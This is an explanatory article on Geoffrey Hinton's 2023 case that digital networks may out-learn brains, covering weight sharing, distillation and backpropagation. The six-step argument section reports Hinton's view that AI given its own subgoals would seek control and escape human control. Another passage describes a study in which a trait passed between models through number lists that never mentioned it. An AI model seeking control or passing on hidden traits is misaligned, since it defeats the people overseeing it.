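# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 argument that digital networks learn better than brains

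## What did Geoffrey Hinton say when he left Google in 2023?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks underlies most current artificial intelligence. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google after ten years and told several journalists that he had changed his mind about how brains compare with artificial neural networks. For nearly his whole career, he had thought that the brain learned better and that artificial networks were rough imitations of it. He now thought that digital networks might be the better form of intelligence, that they could overtake people within a few years or decades, and that people might then be unable to control them.

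Hinton had helped build the technology he was warning about. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation, still the standard method of training networks, widely known. In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Google then bought their small company for $44 million (Fortune, 2023). Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. In a telephone interview just after he heard about the Nobel, he said he hoped the award would make people take his fears more seriously (Nobel Prize, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024).

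### Networks, weights and language models

A neural network is a computer program that loosely imitates a web of nerve cells. It has layers of simple units, with connections from each layer to the next. Each connection has an adjustable number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. Hinton likes to describe the weights as votes. In a 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he illustrated a small amount of learning with a unit that goes from giving 2.4 votes to giving 2.5 votes for another unit to turn on. The weights hold what the network has learned, so copying them copies the knowledge.

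Training sets the weights. They start random, so the network's first outputs are useless. A training program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and uses backpropagation to pass the error backwards through the layers. This yields the gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would most reduce the error. The program makes those changes, or a fraction of them, and repeats the process with more examples.

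A large language model is a very big network that first learns to predict the next word in a text. If the text so far is "fish and" and the next word is "chips", the prediction was probably good and the weights hardly change. If the next word is "cucumber", the error is large and the weights change more. Hinton uses this example to explain how a listener's brain might learn from a sentence, but the same principle applies to language models. Two such models are relevant here. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google had built PaLM a year earlier.

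### The departure and the reasons for it

The news came out on Monday 1 May 2023, in an interview with the *New York Times*. Hinton told the paper that he could not easily see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The same day, he objected to the reading of his departure as a protest against Google. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) covers both the interview and the reply.

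That week, Hinton gave interviewers slightly different lists of reasons for leaving. Lazarus (2023), who met him ten minutes after the *Times* published its story, got the fullest list in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the *Spectator*. Hinton said that he was 75 and found technical work harder because it meant holding many fine details in his head. He also wanted to say good things about Google, and people would believe them more readily if he no longer worked there. Finally, he had noticed that he censored himself. He thought this came with working for any organisation, even if nobody told employees what to say. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* also reports the first two reasons, and quotes him putting the first more bluntly: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire."

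Two days after the *Times* interview, Hinton spoke at *MIT Technology Review*'s EmTech Digital conference. There, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he gave his age as one reason for leaving Google and added another, his new view of how human and digital intelligence compare.

Press accounts tended to attribute Hinton's resignation to his concerns about AI and leave out his wish to retire. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), he resigned "specifically to share his concerns", and TIME cited his wish to speak freely and his regret over helping create the technology. In the 2025 podcast, however, Hinton said he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire; he was making more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him. His wish to talk freely at the MIT conference determined only the exact date. Google had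 encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and he could have done so, but he would have felt it was wrong to say things that might damage the company while it employed him.

The later account doesn't contradict anything Hinton said in 2023, but it changes what one can infer from his resignation, since he would have left the job anyway. The evidence that he had changed his mind is in his statements, some of which he made before he left. When CBS News asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied that it was "not inconceivable". Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* includes this answer alongside his statements from May.

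Hinton was less consistent about whether he regretted his work. The BBC reported that he did, but he told Lazarus that he did not really have regrets. Until very recently, he said, the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks remote, so his decision to work on AI was wise when he made it, even if it may turn out to have been unfortunate.

### What he had believed before

Hinton gave up three beliefs at about the same time. The oldest was that brains learn better than artificial networks. He told Lazarus that he had believed this for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject, and that he and his colleagues had seen their own systems as "kind of wimpy attempts to mimic the brain".

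This belief led naturally to a second, that networks would improve as researchers made them more like brains. The second belief had guided Hinton's choice of field. When most of the discipline was trying to build intelligence out of logic and explicit rules, he wanted to model it on the brain, because the brain is what makes people intelligent. The belief also made him doubt backpropagation, his best-known method. By 2017 he was "deeply suspicious" of it and thought the field should drop it and find another path, according to an Axios interview relayed in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*. At the end of 2022 he was still proposing a replacement. In his last project at Google, he studied whether language models could run on low-power analog hardware, which resembles the brain more closely than digital chips do. While working on this, he came to think the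 digital machines had the advantage.

Hinton's third belief, which most researchers shared, was that AI smarter than people was a long way off. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away", he told the *Times*, in a passage that WHDH carried. He already worried about how people would use AI. He loathed autonomous weapons, was concerned about propaganda, and had warned in a 2021 commencement address that not all the effects of rapid progress would be good. But he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that the technology itself might wipe out humanity.

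The forecasts he gave in 2023 were much shorter, though they do not all refer to the same event. In March he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He now thought they were very close to it and would be much more intelligent in the future. He was more guarded with the BBC, saying that as far as he could tell they were not more intelligent than people yet, but soon might be. He gave his most careful forecast in a *Guardian* interview of 5 May, which Technology Times reprinted in part. He put the critical moment five to 20 years away, but would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. He said he had lost his confidence that it was distant when he realised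 how different biological and digital intelligence are. By June 2025 his guess for superintelligence, meaning a system much smarter than people at almost everything, was ten to 20 years, with 50 still possible.

Hinton's new estimate was a wide range of dates, most of them much earlier than his old ones. Bengio had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but Hinton did not ask for work on AI to stop. He told the BBC that he expected far more benefit than harm in the shorter term, and that if the United States stopped, China would take a big lead.

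### The argument in six steps

Hinton warned of several dangers in those weeks, among them fake images and text, lost jobs, and robot soldiers. All of these arise from what people might do with AI, and they would be dangers even if machines never matched human beings. His argument about digital intelligence is separate. He never set it out as a numbered list, so the outline below combines points from the interviews and from the abstract of a talk he gave at MIT that November.

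1. Copies of a digital network can share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then pool the results by averaging, as Hinton wrote in the abstract, Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*. People have to teach one another, which is slow. He asked the BBC's audience to imagine 10,000 people, all of whom automatically knew whatever any one of them had learnt.

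2. Backpropagation may be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. Language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, Hinton told the EmTech audience, and yet they know something like a thousand times as much as a person.

3. The remaining gap is small. GPT-4 already had far more general knowledge than any human being, and it could do simple reasoning, though not as well as people can.

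4. Machines will therefore become more intelligent than people, and probably soon.

5. Such machines will seek control, because control helps with almost any other goal. They need no built-in wish for power. It is enough that people let them choose their own subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to a task, and Hinton expected people to do so because it makes the systems more efficient.

6. Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. The only case Hinton could offer Lazarus was a baby and its mother, and there, he pointed out, the mother's own nature makes her unable to bear the crying and the difference in intelligence is not very great. He expected a far larger difference between people and future machines, and in the *Guardian* he compared it to the one between people and frogs.

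Steps 1 to 4 make up the capability claim, that digital networks will soon become more intelligent than people. Steps 5 and 6 make up the control claim, that people may be unable to control systems more intelligent than themselves.

The first two steps are about how machines learn. They give a reason to expect machines to pull ahead at some point, but not a date. Step 3 suggests it would be soon, because if GPT-4 was already close, there was not much further to go. Step 4 combines the results of the first three, and the later steps build on it. Step 5 adds goals and some power to act on them, which intelligence alone does not supply. That is why Hinton asked Lazarus to picture a household robot much smarter than its owner instead of a chatbot that only answers questions. Step 6 is about whether machines would succeed in what they tried to do.

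A person can accept the capability claim but reject the control claim. In the 2025 podcast, Hinton described LeCun, his former postdoctoral researcher, as confident that people would build these systems to be obedient and so always stay in charge. He placed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is sure that superintelligent machines would kill everyone, at the other end. Hinton called both positions extreme. His own conclusion was a tentative probability. When Lazarus pressed him for a figure in 2023, he said 50 per cent, reasoning that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give them equal odds. (He credited this principle to Pascal, but it is more usually attributed to Laplace.) Two years later his figure was 10 to 20 per cent, which he called a gut feeling.

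## Why can copies of a digital network share what they learn when brains cannot?

The analog project that changed Hinton's mind was an attempt to save electricity. Large language models need megawatts of power, while a brain runs on about 30 watts, and he wanted to run the models on about as little power as a brain uses. He came to see that digital computation allows copies that work in exactly the same way, which he called "something the brain can never have" in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

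### Mortal computation

A digital chip uses much of its power to compute exactly. It drives each transistor hard enough to count as fully on or fully off, so small differences between transistors do not affect the result. Two chips that hold the same weights and receive the same input give the same output. An engineer can store the weights, scrap the hardware, and load the weights onto new machines years later, which is why Hinton calls such a model immortal.

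Analog hardware uses the physics of a circuit to multiply a signal by a weight. The circuit applies a voltage (the signal) to a component with a certain conductance (the weight), and the charge that flows is the product. A digital chip needs roughly 256 one-bit operations for the same multiplication, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026), a summary of a lecture Hinton gave at Queen's University that January. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers one bit at a time takes about 16 × 16, or 256, operations.

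No two analog components behave quite alike. Suppose a connection on one chip passes 10 per cent more charge than its setting implies, and the same connection on a second chip passes 10 per cent less. A setting of 2.0 learned on the first chip acts as 2.2 there, but as 1.8 when copied to the second. One such error would hardly matter, but a large network has billions of connections, and the errors of each layer feed into the next. The settings therefore work properly only on the chip that learned them. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge is lost when that chip fails.

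Sharing is harder still between brains, because a connection in one person's brain has no counterpart in anyone else's. A student could not use even a perfect record of a physicist's synapses to work out which of her own synapses to change.

Hinton introduced the term in December 2022 in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, which proposed a replacement for backpropagation. Backpropagation needs an accurate model of what every unit computes, and nobody has one for a chip with many unknown quirks. His method doesn't need such a model. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data.

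The line between mortal and immortal is less sharp in practice than these words suggest. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan, Okazaki and colleagues at IBM, 2023) describes loading the weights of a trained network onto analog chips, which then recognised speech almost as accurately as the software version. So an analog machine can receive weights from another machine, at least approximately. Sharing what the chips learn afterwards is harder, because chips that kept learning separately would each adapt to the quirks of their own hardware and become less alike.

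*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) questions comparing brains and processors by power alone, with tens of watts for the brain and hundreds for a single Nvidia H100. Watts measure the rate of energy use, so a machine that draws more power may still use less energy on a task if it finishes sooner or serves many people at once. Hinton's argument does not depend on the outcome of this comparison, since he treats the energy use as necessary for sharing. He also used it to explain why evolution never produced digital intelligence, which he said was too energy-intensive to evolve and "needed us to create it". He made the remark at an October 2023 panel at MIT, recorded by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023).

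### How the copies pool what they learn

AI companies routinely use the averaging that Hinton describes in, for instance, CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Years before him, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Kaj Sotala listed easy sharing among the advantages of digital minds. The averaging method has four steps.

1. K copies of a network start with identical weights.
2. Each copy processes different data, and backpropagation gives it a gradient.
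3. The copies exchange their gradients and compute the average.
4. Every copy changes its weights by the same amount. The copies are now identical again, and the cycle can repeat.

For any one weight *w*, the rule is:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here g₁ is the gradient the first copy computed for that weight, g₂ is the second copy's, and so on. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size.

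The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w* to get its output. Two copies of it both start with *w* = 1. The first copy gets an input of 1, and the right output is 3. The second gets an input of 2, and the right output is 4. If the error measure is half the squared difference, the gradient is (output − right answer) × input, which is −2 for the first copy and −4 for the second. The average is −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, applying this average moves both copies to *w* = 1.3.

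Both copies have now learned from both examples, though each processed only one. If they continue, they settle at *w* = 2.2, a compromise that fits both examples as well as a single weight can. Alone, the first copy would have settled at 3 and the second at 2. A network with billions of weights is far better able to fit different examples without such a compromise.

A single copy that processed both examples before each update would have made exactly the same changes, so the second copy speeds up learning but doesn't increase what the network can learn.

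Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives figures for estimating how much time sharing saves. Its largest model had 405 billion weights, and for much of the training Meta used 16,384 processors. Each copy of the network needed 128 of them, so 128 copies could run at once, each working on 16 stretches of text at a time. Meta put the total at 30.84 million processor-hours, or about 11 weeks on all the processors. A single copy would have needed about 27 years.

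This complicates Hinton's explanation of why chatbots know so much. In RNZ's *Artificial intelligence found to be 'superior to biological intelligence'* (2024), he said that GPT-4 knew thousands of times more than any one person because its many copies gave it thousands of times more experience. Llama's training text came to more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps 12 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 27 years without sleeping would get through fewer than four billion. So even without other copies, the lone copy would have read about 3,000 times as much as the person. Some of its speed comes from applying the same weights to 16 texts at once, which is pooling on a small scale. But much of the advantage that Hinton credits to copying comes from the speed of the hardware.

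### What 10,000 copies are worth

Hinton's usual example has 10,000 copies of a network. Each copy computes its gradient from a small sample of the data, so the gradient differs from the true one by a random amount. Averaging the gradients reduces this noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of copies. If a single copy's gradient is typically off by σ, the average of K independent ones is typically off by σ/√K. With 10,000 copies, the noise in each step of learning is about 100 times smaller, not 10,000 times.

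The benefit of a cleaner gradient depends on how noisy it was to start with. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, from 2018, McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI derived a simple rule for it:

progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + N/B)

B is the batch size, the number of examples all the copies together process before an update. N is the noise scale, the random variation between examples relative to the strength of the true gradient. When B is far below N, doubling the number of copies nearly doubles the progress from each update, because a more accurate gradient estimate allows a larger step. More copies add little once B is far above N, because the estimate is already almost exact.

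Suppose that N equals the amount of data 1,000 copies process in one step. The rule then gives these values:

| Copies | Noise, compared with one copy | Share of the greatest possible progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1/10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1/32 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1/100 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1/316 | 99% |

Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 takes ten times as much computing per step but makes each step less than twice as useful. The useful limit on batch size, the amount of data processed per step, varies greatly with the task. McCandlish and colleagues put it at tens of thousands of examples for recognising photographs and at millions for agents that play the video game Dota 2. The limit also rises during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the network improves. Meta raised its batch size in stages, from four million tokens to 16 million.

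### Teaching as imitation

People cannot average their synapses, so they teach each other what they know. Hinton likens this to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. He told Thompson in the Digital Watch interview that when he talks, his listeners try to work out how to change their synapses so that they might have said the same thing.

Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation in a 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The method conveys much more information between networks than speech does between people. Each word a speaker picks conveys about six bits, whereas a teacher network can supply a probability for each of some 32,000 tokens that might come next, and even the low probabilities are informative. In Hinton's example from image recognition, a network shown a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a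 far smaller one to "carrot". A student network that learns to match these probabilities learns something about how cars, trucks and carrots are related, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

Because distillation uses only outputs, it also works between networks of different designs, where averaging weights would be meaningless. But it can transmit more when both networks start from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, from 2025, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the same base model on those lists, and it began to name the owl as its favourite animal far more often, though the lists never mentioned owls. The effect disappeared when the second model came from a different base model. No two people start from the same weights, so people have no equivalent way to pass on traits.

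### Counting the bits

Hinton often describes the difference in terms of bandwidth. A sentence carries around 100 bits. If a network has a trillion weights and sends a 16-bit number for each, one exchange carries 16 trillion bits, or 160 billion times as much as a sentence.

Hinton's figures vary between talks. The abstract for his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital networks as sharing what they learn "millions of times" more efficiently than people, and in January 2026 he said billions. In another talk, summarised by Stellar Moments, he compared a billion bits with the 100 in a sentence, a factor of ten million. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he assumed about one bit per connection, so a trillion connections meant a trillion bits. *How AI Works and How it will Transform our Lives* (2026),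 a set of lecture slides, compares speeds of 2,000 bits a minute for speech and 600 billion for machines, a ratio of 300 million. These figures are rough illustrations based on different assumptions, not measurements.

They also count the size of the message without considering how much of it is new information. In Meta's training run, each copy processed about 131,000 tokens per update. The model had a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carried at most 17 bits, and the whole text at most 2.2 million bits. A gradient for 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 6.5 trillion bits, around three million times as many. But all the copies had the same weights, so any of them could have calculated the gradient from the text, and it could not contain more information about the world than the text did. The copies could have sent one another the text instead, but then each would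 have had to process all of it. Exchanging gradients lets each copy use the processing the others have already done.

Engineers have found that copies can learn together while exchanging much less data. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, from 2017, Lin, Han, Mao and colleagues found that 99.9 per cent of the exchange was redundant, and cut the traffic by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng, Rusu and colleagues published in 2023, each copy trains alone for 500 steps before the copies average the total changes in their weights. Eight copies trained this way did as well as copies that shared at every step, with 500 times less communication.

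Two successors to DiLoCo appeared in 2025. *Streaming DiLoCo* sends the weight changes in portions, using four bits for each number, so that the copies can keep training in the meantime. *SparseLoCo* sends only the largest 1 to 3 per cent of the changes, at two bits each, and still outperformed the original DiLoCo. If the same method worked on a trillion-weight network, each exchange would take roughly 40 billion bits, plus a record of which weights the changes belonged to, and would happen only once in many steps.

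That is still as many bits as 400 million sentences. Hinton's raw figures greatly overstate the knowledge that passes between copies, but no plausible correction brings them down to the rate of human speech. The figure for speech also understates a little what a listener learns. "The bridge is out" carries few bits, but a driver who hears it can change her whole route because she already knows about bridges, rivers and the other roads into town.

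### Sharing in training and sharing in use

Almost all of this pooling takes place before the public uses a model. When millions of people talk to a chatbot, they are using copies with identical weights, but those weights stay fixed. If a user tells one copy that her dog is called Biscuit, the name becomes part of that conversation's text and isn't passed to the other copies. Many chatbots can save written notes about a user and read them in later conversations, but this doesn't change the weights either. Companies also train later models on some of their users' conversations, so information given to one copy may reach a newer model months later. Hinton told RNZ that copies could share what they learned "more or less instantly" and called them "a kind of hive mind", which is a fair description of training but misleading about chatbots in use.

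Digital hardware allows copies of a network to share what they learn while people are using them, and Google has done this for years with small networks. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao, Mathews and colleagues, 2018) describes how a phone keyboard's network, with only about 1.4 million weights, learns to suggest the next word. Each phone trains its own copy on what its owner types and sends the weight changes to a server, which averages them and returns the improved network to all the phones.

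Large models are harder to update, partly because new lessons overwrite old ones. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a language model on new facts in the ordinary way, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the small part of the model's memory most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent and the model learned just as much. Users could also teach a model things it shouldn't learn. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist abuse.

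Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means learning while working without losing earlier knowledge. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), said in September 2025 that it was something "we don't yet have", in the Shanghai government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Companies have since moved some way towards it. In March 2026 the makers of the coding tool Cursor reported releasing new versions of their Composer model as often as every five hours, each trained on how users had responded to the one before. Engineers are still retraining the model, and individual copies learn nothing while in use. Even so, a lesson from one programmer's session could reach every user the same day, which is faster than lessons spread in all but a few human professions.

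### Huszár's objection

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, objected in May 2023 that parallel copies help little if each copy learns little from each experience.

The arithmetic of averaging supports him. Sharing saves time but doesn't increase how much a network learns from each example. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn what a person learns from one, the first 1,000 copies only bring it level with that person. Further copies put it ahead only if there is enough new experience for them to learn from.

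Experience is sometimes plentiful. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess by playing against itself on 5,000 processors. It played 44 million games in nine hours, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime, so by human standards it learned very little from each. It still overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. The same approach suits other tasks where a machine can generate its own practice and check the results, such as programming and mathematics. Huszár's objection has more force where experience is scarce, as with a disease that only 50 people in the world have, because any copies beyond the first 50 would have no new patients to study.

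Hinton gave a reply at the CBMM panel, without mentioning Huszár. He said that people who thought the brain learned more from less data had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing. The difference is much smaller, he argued, when the undergraduate and a large language model both attempt a new task. He was referring to few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few examples of a task into the prompt and the model picks up the pattern. On this view, both learners do well because they already know a great deal.

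Google's Gemini team reported in 2024 that it had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Aycock, Stap, Wu and colleagues later found that nearly all the book's benefit came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. The model still learned very fast, but less like a student working through a textbook than the first result suggested.

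Few-shot learning only partly answers Huszár, because what a model learns from a prompt never enters its weights, so copies cannot share it by averaging. Hinton's argument requires learning to be both fast and shared, but a network's quick learning from a prompt lasts only for one conversation, and the learning in its weights that every copy can share is slow. Engineers can get closer by distillation, in which they record what the model does with the helpful prompt and then train it to do the same without the prompt. This takes extra computing for every lesson, and the new training can overwrite old knowledge.

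### Libraries, hospitals and other shared memories

Hinton compares a network with a single person, but people have long had ways to pool what they know. Writing preserves some knowledge after a person dies, as it has preserved Euclid's geometry for more than 2,000 years. Institutions also help by dividing the work. A company can build an airliner even though no one person knows how, and its engineers do not need to know everything their colleagues know.

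The language models depend on this pool of human knowledge. At the same MIT panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. People had spent decades building up a huge store of knowledge that the models could draw on. Thousands of copies could each learn something different because millions of people had already written the material down.

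Institutions have no way to put all that knowledge into one person's head. Hinton told Thompson that he would love to have a family doctor who had seen 100 million patients and learned something from each. Medicine approaches this with clinical trials, case reports and guidelines, which condense findings from many patients into a few recommendations. A doctor can read those in an afternoon, but they leave out most of the detail, including any that might have matched her own patient's odd symptoms. A network trained on the original records could keep much more of that detail, and could notice a link between two specialties whose experts never meet.

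However, a community of different people can better catch its own mistakes. Averaging the copies' gradients reduces independent errors, such as random noise, but not errors that all the copies make. Copies with the same weights, training method and data sources will share many errors. Ten thousand doctors who trained in different places have different blind spots, so there is a fair chance that one will notice what the others missed.

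## Is backpropagation a better way to learn than the brain's?

Hinton's second reason for rating digital networks above brains was that backpropagation may be the better learning method. This reason would apply even to a network with no copies. Nobody knows what learning method the brain uses, so he could not compare the two directly. He based his argument on how much knowledge digital networks and brains each acquire, and on his own failure to find a brain-like method that worked as well as backpropagation.

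### Passing the error backwards

A network with a single layer of weights is easy to train because every weight acts directly on the output. In a network with two layers, a weight in the first layer affects the output only through the second, so the right change to it depends on the second layer's weights.

The smallest network that shows the problem has one input, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. Suppose the input is 1. Hidden unit A multiplies it by 2 and hidden unit B multiplies it by 1, so their activities are 2 and 1. The output unit multiplies A's activity by 3 and B's by −1 and adds the results, which gives 5. The right answer is 4, so the error is 1. (Units in real networks also apply a nonlinear step, which this example leaves out.)

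Backpropagation now works from the output towards the input.

1. The gradient for each output weight is the error times the activity that came through that weight. This is 1 × 2 = 2 for A's weight and 1 × 1 = 1 for B's.
2. Each hidden unit receives an error signal of its own, which is the output error times the weight that connects the unit to the output. A's signal is 1 × 3 = 3, and B's is 1 × −1 = −1.
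3. The gradient for each first-layer weight is the hidden unit's error signal times the input, so 3 for A and −1 for B.
4. The training program subtracts a small fraction of each gradient, say a hundredth, from the weight.

The output weights become 2.98 and −1.01, the first-layer weights become 1.97 and 1.01, and the output falls from 5 to about 4.85. The weight into A falls and the weight into B rises, because B's activity lowers the output. A deeper network repeats step 2 for every layer.

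A cruder way to find the same gradient is to change one weight slightly, run the network again on a few hundred examples, and see whether it does better. Hinton described this to Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, as a kind of evolution by small mutations. It would work eventually, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion such trials for each round of changes. Backpropagation calculates the effect of changing every weight from one forward pass and one backward pass.

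### Why a brain might be unable to do it

Francis Crick argued in 1989 that brains were unlikely to use backpropagation. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), such criticisms dampened interest in backpropagation as a theory of the brain until its success in machines revived that interest in the 2010s.

The problem is mostly in step 2. To get A's error signal, the network multiplied the output error by 3, the weight of the forward connection from A. Synapses pass signals mainly in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backward, with strengths that stayed matched to the forward ones as both changed. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

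Backpropagation's timing would also be awkward for a brain. The network has to finish its forward pass, then store the activities from that pass while the error travels back, but eyes and ears keep delivering new signals. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) adds two mismatches. Real neurons send spikes, whereas most artificial units send continuous values, and biological error signals don't usually carry the plus and minus signs that backpropagation relies on.

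Weight transport proved less of an obstacle than it looked. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that small networks still learned when the error was sent back through fixed random weights, a method called feedback alignment. In the example above, suppose the backward weights are 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 3 and −1. Both hidden units then get a signal of 0.5, and the weight into B moves the wrong way. But A affects the output more than B does. The combined effect of the first-layer changes depends on 3 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1, which is positive, so the output still moves towards 4. During training, the forward weights tend to align with the random backward ones, which makes the signals more accurate.

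Feedback alignment does much worse in large networks. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov, Hinton, Lillicrap and others tried it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A network trained with feedback alignment classified about 7 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 29 per cent for a network of the same design trained with backpropagation.

### Hinton's changing view of the brain

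Hinton has gone back and forth on whether the brain uses backpropagation. In a 2017 interview he called himself deeply suspicious of the method, which caused some disturbance in the field. He later told the writer Martin Ford that he had been talking about how to understand the brain, and that the press had left out this context. In that conversation, reposted as *An excerpt from Martin Ford's excellent Architects of Intelligence* (2019), he said there were some reasons to think the brain did not use backpropagation, and that if it did not, its actual method would be worth finding.

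By 2020 he was more favourable. "Backpropagation and the brain", a review he wrote with Lillicrap and three others, argued that the cortex may approximate the method without a separate set of error signals. Feedback connections would nudge each neuron's activity, and the difference between its activity before and after would stand in for the error. In the example, feedback would push A's activity from 2 to 1.97 and B's from 1 to 1.01. A synapse could then get the direction of its change from its own neuron, without information about any weight further along. The review also argued that, since gradients work so well in deep networks, evolution would probably favour "getting as close as possible" to computing them (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*).

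In 2023, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT reported some evidence for signals of this type in mice. The mice learned to rotate a pattern on a screen through the activity of a few chosen neurons. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the pattern towards the rewarded position, and activity in another turned it away. Signals in the neurons' outer branches carried information about error and reward, and their sign depended on the neuron's group, much as A and B received 3 and −1. A single reward signal broadcast to the whole brain could not differ in sign between the groups. The experiment doesn't show that the cortex can pass accurate errors back through many layers, which is what makes backpropagation so effective.

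In his forward-forward paper of December 2022, Hinton again doubted that the brain uses backpropagation, writing that there was no convincing evidence that the cortex sends error derivatives backwards or stores activities for a later backward pass. In 2023 he changed his mind about what followed from this. He no longer saw the brain's method as something for AI researchers to find and copy, because it might simply be worse. He has explained that the brain-like algorithms he was developing worked in small networks, but that backpropagation always did better as the networks grew, and that he began to suspect this was not his fault.

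He has since been less definite about the brain. He told Mounk that it probably has the gradient too but may get it in some other way, and that none of the many theories of how it does so worked really well. In February 2026 he told the podcast StarTalk (2026) that nobody knows how the brain finds out whether to strengthen or weaken a connection. If the brain does get the same gradient in another way, backpropagation can beat it only by being more exact.

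### A trillion connections against 100 trillion

Hinton's main argument that backpropagation is better starts from network size. He told Scott Pelley of CBS, in an interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, that the biggest chatbots have only about a trillion connections, while a human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet the chatbots hold far more knowledge, which suggests that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. At the CBMM panel, he spoke of packing more knowledge into fewer weights. If a model holds 1,000 times as much knowledge as a person in a hundredth of the connections, it stores 100,000 times as much per connection.

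In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information a model's weights can hold. They invented millions of people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, and employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers knew exactly how much information each contained. A birth date picked from 67,200 possible ones carries about 16 bits. They trained language models on short biographies of these people and counted how many bits the models could reproduce. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about two bits per weight, whatever their size or shape. When each appeared 100 times, they stored about one. By this measure, a model with seven billion weights can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined.

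Other tests give different estimates of how much each weight can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest model in those tests had only seven million weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a working range of two to four bits per weight, which would put the capacity of a trillion weights at two to four trillion bits.

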